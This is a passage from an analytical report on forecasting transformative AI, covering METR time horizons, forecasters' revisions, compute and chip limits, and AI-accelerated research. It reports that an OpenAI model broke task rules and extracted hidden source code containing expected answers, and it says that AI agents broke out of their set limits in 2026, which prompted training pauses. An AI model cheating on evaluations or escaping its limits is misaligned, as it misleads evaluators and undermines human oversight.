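The horizon describes how difficult a task is, and an AI usually finishes the task several times faster than a person would. An AI with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

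### The slope depends on the starting year

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version of the measurement, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. On this version, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time depends on the set of tasks and the starting year.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
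|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old results for models before 2023) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

When METR switched to the new tasks, its time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the growth between them look faster. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Some of the apparent speed-up since 2023 therefore comes from the change in tasks, but the old tasks also showed faster growth since 2024.

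Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, November 2026) cites a report in The Information that gave 3.6 months.

However, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take people two minutes. Models can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which makes the recent trend look steeper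 than it should. But progress stayed fast afterwards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon doubled 2.4 times in nine months, or about once every 3.7 months.

By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). If the horizon doubles every four months, that range covers 15 months of progress. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. People had timed only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates.

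Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, exploited bugs or broke the rules of its tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

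In November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of their report that abilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### From a horizon to a date

Suppose that the required horizon is one working year, or 2,000 hours, and that the best model in spring 2026 had a horizon of 16 hours. The horizon then has to grow 125-fold, and

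log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7 doublings.

The wait is 1.7 years if each doubling takes 89 days, 2.3 years if it takes four months, and about four years if it takes seven months. The table also covers a required horizon of three years and a required success rate of 80%. The 80% rows start from a horizon of about 4 hours, the writer Naam's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

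| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 89 days | Wait at 4 months | Wait at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year at 50% success | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| Three years at 50% success | 8.6 | 2.1 years | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| One year at 80% success | 9.0 | 2.2 years | 3.0 years | 5.2 years |
| Three years at 80% success | 10.6 | 2.6 years | 3.5 years | 6.2 years |

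The dates run from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2032, counting from spring 2026. The November figures, a 40-hour horizon in autumn 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, give a one-year horizon in mid-2028. That is within the range and close to the date implied by the 2.3-year wait in the first row.

As with Cotra's forecast, an error in the required level shifts the forecast date only slightly when growth is fast. If the horizon doubles every four months, tripling the required horizon adds about six months. Misjudging the growth rate shifts the date more. In early 2025, a forecaster who started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon and assumed a seven-month doubling time would have expected a 12-hour horizon in March 2027. On METR's central estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 reached it in February 2026, thirteen months earlier than forecast. In the random-walk model, this error comes from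 misjudging the drift, and it grows with every further doubling.

The doubling time may itself keep shrinking. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, seven doublings would take 21 months instead of 28. The horizon would then become infinite after 40 months, because

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40.

An infinite horizon would mean that a model's chance of success no longer fell as tasks got longer, which might happen if the model could check its own work and recover from every mistake. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches an infinite horizon, but later measurements of the longest horizons are too noisy to show whether this is still true.

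### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project uses these trends to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A forecaster first chooses the time horizon that such a coder would need. The group's model then estimates how much effective compute would produce that horizon and projects when a company will have that much, allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. Each member then adjusts the resulting date for whatever they think the model leaves out.

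In April 2025 the group published a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The members' own forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The table shows the median dates that two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave for the arrival of an automated coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
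|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, list the reasons for the April change. They switched to METR's new tasks and added newly tested models. Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered from three years to one the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

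That last change was a judgment about the target. It removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. His median moved by a year and a half, so this change explains roughly a third of the shift. The group lists no such change for Lifland, yet his median moved at least as far. Most of the April revision therefore came from the faster measured trend. METR's change of tasks had steepened that trend, so it was only partly evidence of faster progress in AI.

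By August the group had grown dissatisfied with the horizon as a target. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The remaining growth is therefore

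log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings,

which takes 21 months and gives May 2028.

A target for uplift is easier to defend than a target for horizon, but the starting value is much harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027, 1.2 gives May 2029 and 1.04 gives April 2030. The group found it encouraging that horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method without knowing the other results.

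In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed its forecast mainly because a METR report estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), mostly thanks to AI. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Either METR's estimate is too high or the group's model was badly wrong over a very short period.

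### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* contained many numerical predictions that can be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the quantities they had predicted were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75% in July, and to between 70% and 90% in August. At 80%, the same events would happen between about mid-2027 and autumn 2028.

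They graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they average. The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They explain why they prefer the lower figure, so they don't seem to have picked the most flattering one.

A forecast can miss the horizon by a lot and the date by only months. When GPT-5 came out, a commenter on tdo's post noted that the scenario's curve had an 80% horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. The commenter called this strong evidence against the curve and did not expect a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon to appear that year. By Naam's figure, one appeared a few months into 2026.

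### Whether forecasts agree and hold still

If people could closely predict the arrival date of transformative AI from trends, forecasters who studied the same trends should give similar dates, and their forecasts should change little from year to year.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same data and the same model, but their median dates for the automated coder were two years apart. The median of their third author, Brendan Halstead, fell in between, at January 2029. The late ends of their forecasts differ far more. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. All three get a fairly similar early date from the trend, but they can't use it to estimate the date if the trend fails. Others who follow the subject closely also disagree about the November revision. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No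 Time*, gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and thinks many people who changed their minds that month should have done so earlier on evidence they already had.

In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" moved 18 years earlier in about two and a half years, from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. A revision that large means the 2060 date was much less certain than a single year suggests, even though it is sensible to revise after surprising news and the period included the release of ChatGPT.

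The December 2024 dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor are 56 years apart, an unexplained gap three times as large as that shift. The gap weakens the surveys as evidence about either date, since many respondents evidently have no settled view.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. For experts, an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and a 50% chance that such an arrival comes by 2050, give only about a 40% chance of arrival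 by 2050.

Metaculus forecasters have moved in the opposite direction from the AI Futures Project. Between August 2025 and July 2026, their date for "weakly general AI" moved later, to August 2028, while METR's time horizons grew faster than the long-run trend. The Metaculus question is based on a fixed list of tests, so its date may depend partly on whether anyone sets up a system to take them. In July 2026, the forecasters' date for a stricter question, the "first general AI system", was October 2032.

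The people who rely most on capability trends expect an automated coder between 2027 and 2030, while broader panels put AGI in the 2040s or around 2050. The dates differ partly because the two groups are forecasting different things, and partly because they disagree about whether a trend in coding will carry over to other work.

Forecasts of the trend itself have been more accurate. In January 2026 a METR researcher predicted the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the researcher already thought this too low. If the horizon is now about a working week, the outcome is close to the 80th percentile. But the difference between 24 and 40 hours is only about three months of progress. It is much easier to predict next year's horizon than to predict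 what will happen when AI reaches it.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Most of METR's critics, and METR itself, point out that real jobs involve other people, unclear goals and results that nobody can score automatically. METR reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes or require care with limited resources, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence on whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

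Evidence from late 2026 gives this objection considerable support. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities.

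Naam tries to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he extrapolates from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

A constant gap would only delay the date. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the current pace. Part of the gap may also come from how human time is measured, because METR times capable people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels, which is consistent with a constant gap.

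Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Getting from 16 minutes to a working year would take almost 13 doublings, which is a little over four years if each takes four months, but nearly 13 years if the horizon in real work doubles only once a year. Four months of data from one company can't show which rate is closer to the truth. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. But if the slower rate is right, the benchmark measures the wrong thing for forecasting progress in real work, and adding longer tasks of the same kind will not fix that.

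### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks the graph's premise, that problems can be ranked by how long they take people, is flawed. A task can take a person a long time simply because there is a lot of it. METR tries to exclude such cases. For example, it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Witkin also criticises the group of people whose times set the scale as small and unrepresentative.

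If the human times were all wrong by the same proportion, the forecast date would change little. For example, if every time were twice as long as it should be, the true horizon would be half the reported one. That would move the date back by one doubling, or four months, and leave the slope unchanged. An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious because it would change the slope. METR relied on estimated times for most of its longest tasks, and those tasks determine the current slope.

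### No known finishing line

Even with a perfectly measured trend, a forecaster needs to know which horizon amounts to TAI, and nobody has shown this. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this point soon after METR published its first results. Many readers had taken the results to mean AGI within five years, but the piece argued that they showed little about AGI and, if anything, were evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The horizon has since grown much faster than the trend METR reported, which undercuts the argument against aggressive forecasts but not the argument that the results showed little about AGI. An automated coder is also not TAI, so a forecaster who predicts when one will arrive must also argue how soon TAI would follow.

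Trend forecasters can reply, as they can about training compute, that fast growth makes the exact level needed matter little. Someone might think TAI needs a horizon of anywhere from one working month to ten working years. The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 120, which is about seven doublings, or 2.3 years at the present pace.

The reply works only if some point on this scale corresponds to TAI. If today's models fall short of TAI because they lack the judgment to choose a research direction or to tell a good evaluation from a useless one, they may still lack it when they can complete much longer automatically scored software tasks. In that case, it is uncertain whether the scale measures what TAI requires, and the horizon's growth rate can't be used to estimate how many years away TAI is.

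## The argument that AI comes by about 2030 or much later

A forecaster who doesn't know what level TAI requires can still say that AI is most likely to reach it while the inputs to AI research are growing fastest. Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Benjamin Todd have each used this reasoning to argue that the present is an unusual time. Spending, chip production, electricity supply and research staff are all growing at rates that can't last much beyond 2030. The chance of reaching TAI in a given year is therefore high now, and it will fall if growth slows before AI reaches the required level. Shulman, Aschenbrenner and Todd write mostly about AGI, which they expect to be transformative.

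Shulman set out the argument in a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. The compute used for training had grown by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little more than half of that growth came before 2010 and the rest in the next thirteen years, so the pace rose from about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year to about 0.9.

Shulman based his prior on how much computing AGI might require. He doubted that engineers could have built it in AI's early decades, when they had only a tiny fraction of the computing in an insect's brain. He also doubted that they would need as much as evolution used, since evolution passes only a little DNA to each generation and keeps repeating the same fatal mutations. He spread his probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. At the current rate of growth, computing would cover about half of the remaining range in about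 ten years, so he assigned about half of his probability to those years.

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used to reject forecasts that transformative AI would arrive soon. Much as it did to deBoer, it seemed to him a fallacy to think one's own decade so special. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) explains that he changed his mind when he realized he should spread his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over years. Moore's law at its best delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, and he expected more than ten in the 2020s.

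Aschenbrenner thinks most of this growth can happen only once. Developers can go from spending a million dollars on a model to building a cluster of chips worth $100 billion or even $1 trillion, but after that their spending can grow little faster than the economy. Chip designers have made large gains by specialising chips for AI, and by 2030 they will have few such gains left to make. Most of the talented people who could work on algorithms will already be doing so. He accepts that people can disagree about the median date, but thinks the most likely year should still fall late in this decade.

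Todd's version, at 80,000 Hours, is the most recent. In his account, revenue from AI has to cover the cost of the next round of training, and AI has to start contributing to its own research, before money, chips and researchers run short. He expects the outcome to be clear between about 2028 and 2032. If growth in both compute and research staff slows dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

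### How far the yearly chance would fall

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the required level lies within the next four orders of magnitude of training compute, spread evenly. Each order of magnitude then carries 12.5 percentage points. If compute grows fivefold a year, it covers 0.70 orders of magnitude, and the chance of TAI in the first year is

0.70 × 12.5% ≈ 9%.

If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, it covers 0.18 orders of magnitude, and the chance is about 2%.

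The table starts at the end of 2026 and assumes that growth drops from the faster rate to the slower one in a single step.

| Fivefold growth lasts until | Chance of TAI by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2035 | Year when the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 22% | 33% | 2043 |
| End of 2030 | 35% | 46% | 2037 |
| No slowdown | 35% | over 50% | 2032 |

Two extra years of fast growth make the last date six years earlier, because one year at the faster rate produces as much growth as four years at the slower rate.

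The hazard in Gott's rule falls a little with every year of waiting, but in the first row here it rises from 9% to nearly 11% by the end of 2028. It rises because compute passes some of the candidate levels without transformative AI arriving, so fewer levels remain. When compute growth slows, the hazard drops to under 3%.

That fourfold drop depends only on the two growth rates, while the 9% also depends on the prior. Cotra's estimates of the required compute covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. Spreading all the probability evenly over 20 orders of magnitude would give each one 5%, and the yearly chance would be 3.5% before the slowdown and 0.9% after it. The argument is therefore stronger evidence that the chance will fall than that it is high now.

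Todd has published rough odds of 40% for a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects in the next few years, 30% for a medium one, in which this happens later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else. If the fast scenario runs from October 2026 to the end of 2029, its hazard is about 15% a year. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, the hazard for 2030 to 2035 is about 11% a year. This fall is much smaller than the fourfold one, partly because he thinks AI could be nearly transformative when growth slows and get the rest of the way in the early 2030s. He warns that his figures can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next, which is enough to remove the fall or make it much steeper.

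The yearly chance of transformative AI arriving falls fourfold only if algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth does. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year after compute growth slows, effective compute will still grow 4.5-fold a year, down from 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is a drop of less than half.

### Money, chips and power

The largest companies' planned spending shows no slowdown yet. After their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware (2026) put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for the year at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. At that growth rate, the four would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, or roughly 5% of world output. Investors would fund this spending only if AI earned money on a similar scale, which is possible. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of the leading AI developers at about $100 billion a year, growing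 more than threefold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $10 trillion around 2030.

Chips are a harder limit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. For years, production of AI chips could grow much faster than chip production as a whole by taking capacity from mobile phones. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put AI's share of TSMC's most advanced production at about 5%. Todd now puts it at around half. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but if Todd's is right, AI's share can only double once more.

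After that, AI chips can multiply only as fast as TSMC builds factories, and the factories need lithography machines that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes. Even at full stretch, ASML might supply enough of them to raise world chip production by only 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also becomes 30% more efficient a year, computing power grows by

1.2 × 1.3 ≈ 1.56,

which is where Todd's figure of about 50% a year comes from.

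Electricity may become scarce at about the same time. Todd expects AI chips to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 if they keep selling at the present level, and a further tenfold expansion would take 40% or more. Other estimates for 2028 range from 3.5% to over 8%, and a tenfold expansion from the upper end would take most of the country's supply.

Todd also gives reasons to doubt these limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the current price for it. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years, and an industry with trillions in revenue could pay for far more factories, though they would still take years to build.

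Epoch AI centred its own 2025 argument on this delay. The bigger the expansion a developer wants, the longer it has to wait between planning a model and releasing it.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
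| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Because nobody knows how well the next expansion will pay, investors prefer to expand in steps and check the returns from each before funding the next. Longer lead times make them wait longer at each step. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. At the time, OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but accounting for longer lead times moved the projected date to around 2035.

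Writing in 2025, Epoch AI allowed for exceptions. The company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years, and governments could speed up construction. Developers could also keep training runs growing fivefold for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute. That extra year or two is now running out.

### What slower compute would do to capabilities

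Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*. Algorithms improve by much the same equation that Davidson used for research, with the compute spent on experiments, *E*, in place of researchers:

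d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*.

Once this process settles, *A* grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If developers keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, everything on the right-hand side of the model grows in step with total compute. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues derive that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving compute growth therefore halves horizon growth, or reduces it by about 45% if progress also depends on the number of human researchers and that number keeps growing as before.

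They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. On logarithmic scales, the plot of horizon against compute was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat at the top. They call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families.

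They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder targets are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

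Recent events count against the assumption that the horizon grows in fixed proportion to compute. The horizon began doubling about every four months instead of every seven. If the assumption held, compute would have grown correspondingly faster, but Todd says that the growth of pretraining, the first and formerly largest stage of training, has slowed somewhat. He attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which an AI model trains on problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it.

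So AI's abilities can improve faster than the growth of compute suggests. Yet the shift to reinforcement learning is another one-time gain, since from now on the compute used for it can grow only as fast as total compute. Todd replies that researchers have found a new source of progress every year or two, usually when the old one was weakening. He expects this to continue while compute and talent keep growing, but he doubts that growth will last beyond the early 2030s.

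### Erdil and Besiroglu's reading

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, formerly of Epoch AI, looked at the same growth in compute and predicted a much later date. They had just founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so they had no obvious motive to play AI down. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Erdil guessed that around 2045 AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does. Besiroglu guessed about five years earlier.

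In their account, training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012, and this had given AI perhaps three broad abilities: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning abstractly in areas such as mathematics and code. That is about one ability for every three orders of magnitude. AI may still lack several others, such as staying coherent over long projects, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as people do. Besiroglu thought that compute could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power and chip factories took up a sizeable fraction of world output.

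Suppose compute grows fivefold a year from April 2025 until it has risen by three and a half orders of magnitude, in about 2030, and 1.5-fold a year after that. If AI lacked one ability, it would gain it in 2029. If it lacked two, it would need six orders of magnitude more compute and would have both in 2044. If it lacked three, it would have them all in about 2061. Erdil and Besiroglu's view is therefore consistent with the claim that AI comes by about 2030 or much later. They expect it later because they think more is missing than Todd does.

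The argument's weak point is how it counts abilities, because there is no agreed list of them. Someone who split "language" into two abilities would find that new ones arrive more often. Besiroglu also pointed out that an ability can look easy once it has been achieved. Teaching models to reason took little extra compute, but only because developers had already spent years building the underlying models.

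Some evidence since the interview goes against Erdil and Besiroglu. According to Todd, many software engineers felt by early 2026, less than a year later, that AI agents had become reliable enough to be extremely useful for coding. This looks like part of the independence that the two thought was missing. But the results that Besiroglu said would change his mind have not clearly occurred. One was an AI that could finish an arbitrary new video game with no guides online. Anthropic's Fable 5 has completed *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, but that game is over twenty years old and fans have documented it thoroughly. Another was revenue of around $500 billion at OpenAI. He already thought $100 billion fairly likely, and all the leading developers together now earn roughly that much.

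### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress might also continue after chips and researchers run short if AI does more of the research itself. Shulman argues this from the history of computer chips, where research effort grew 18-fold while the computing power that a dollar buys rose a millionfold. A millionfold rise is about 20 doublings, so each doubling took only about 16% more researchers. If AI did the work, twice the computing power would mean twice as many researchers, far more than the next doubling needs. He expects software to matter even more than hardware, because better software can run at once on every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards.

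Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. By his figures that is at least five orders of magnitude, more than the first table covers in total. He grants that a million times as much research labour would not make progress a million times faster, because researchers need compute for experiments, but he assumes it would still be ten times faster.

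Bottlenecks could keep the effect much smaller. In Todd's example, an engineer spends half her time coding. If AI makes her coding ten times faster, she works only 1.8 times as fast overall, and even instant coding would only double her speed. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues more broadly that friction limits the speedup. On this view, AI becomes central to AI development, but the more agents and compute a developer adds, the more effort goes into repetition, so progress is closer to linear than explosive.

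Whether AI research can sustain its own progress depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) map the loops through which better AI helps produce still better AI. For each link in a loop, they take the elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, and then multiply the elasticities together. As a hypothetical example, if the product is 0.5, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If the product is 1.1, each improvement is larger than the last and the process sustains itself.

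Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for that, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also separate narrow from broad abilities, because AI might become very good at improving its scores on AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill complain that people have caused a lot of confusion by using "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things.

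*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar test, borrowed from epidemiology. A "reproduction number" above 1 means that gains grow from one generation of AI to the next. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates, so a forecaster who watches only the speed of progress could miss the change.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) has the most striking result on the other side. It adds a second loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, growth becomes explosive within six years. This is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, because that calculation describes the loops as they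 are in 2026, while the simulation assumes AI has already automated software research. Neither paper gives a date for that automation.

Algorithmic progress could make up for a compute slowdown without an explosive speed-up. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold, algorithms would have to improve tenfold a year to keep the same pace, about 2.1 times as fast on the logarithmic scale. They would need a larger boost if the compute shortage also slowed experiments.

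Current estimates are close to that figure, but they conflict. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a range that extended down to 1.3 times. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Both could be right if the speed-up is recent. In surveys, Anthropic staff estimated a 1.25-fold boost to coding and, seven months later, a fourfold boost, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and coding is only part of research. If the true rate is near 2 times and holds, a shortage of chips after 2028 need not slow AI much, and the case for a sharp fall in the yearly chance of transformative AI is weak. If it is nearer 1.3 times, most of that fall would still occur.

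### Pauses in 2026

Developers can also choose to slow down, as several companies did in the summer and autumn of 2026 after AI agents broke out of the limits set for them.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident on September 20, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models, covering training, testing and use with outside tools. It gave no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

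On September 28 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The setback seems to have been short, because Hong was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at Epoch AI before the end of the year.

Interruptions of a few weeks hardly change a forecast. If transformative AI has a 9% chance of arriving in a given year, two weeks without any progress by anyone would lower that chance by about a third of a percentage point. These pauses lowered it by less, because other developers kept working and builders continued work on new data centres.

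Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a longer slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), one that would gain "an extra year or two". His proposed steps include outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

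The delay from a slowdown of that length depends on what stops. If compute stopped growing for two years and then grew as before, the even-odds date in the table's first row would move from 2043 to 2045. If companies stopped training but kept buying chips, they would resume with many more chips and could make up part of the lost time within months.
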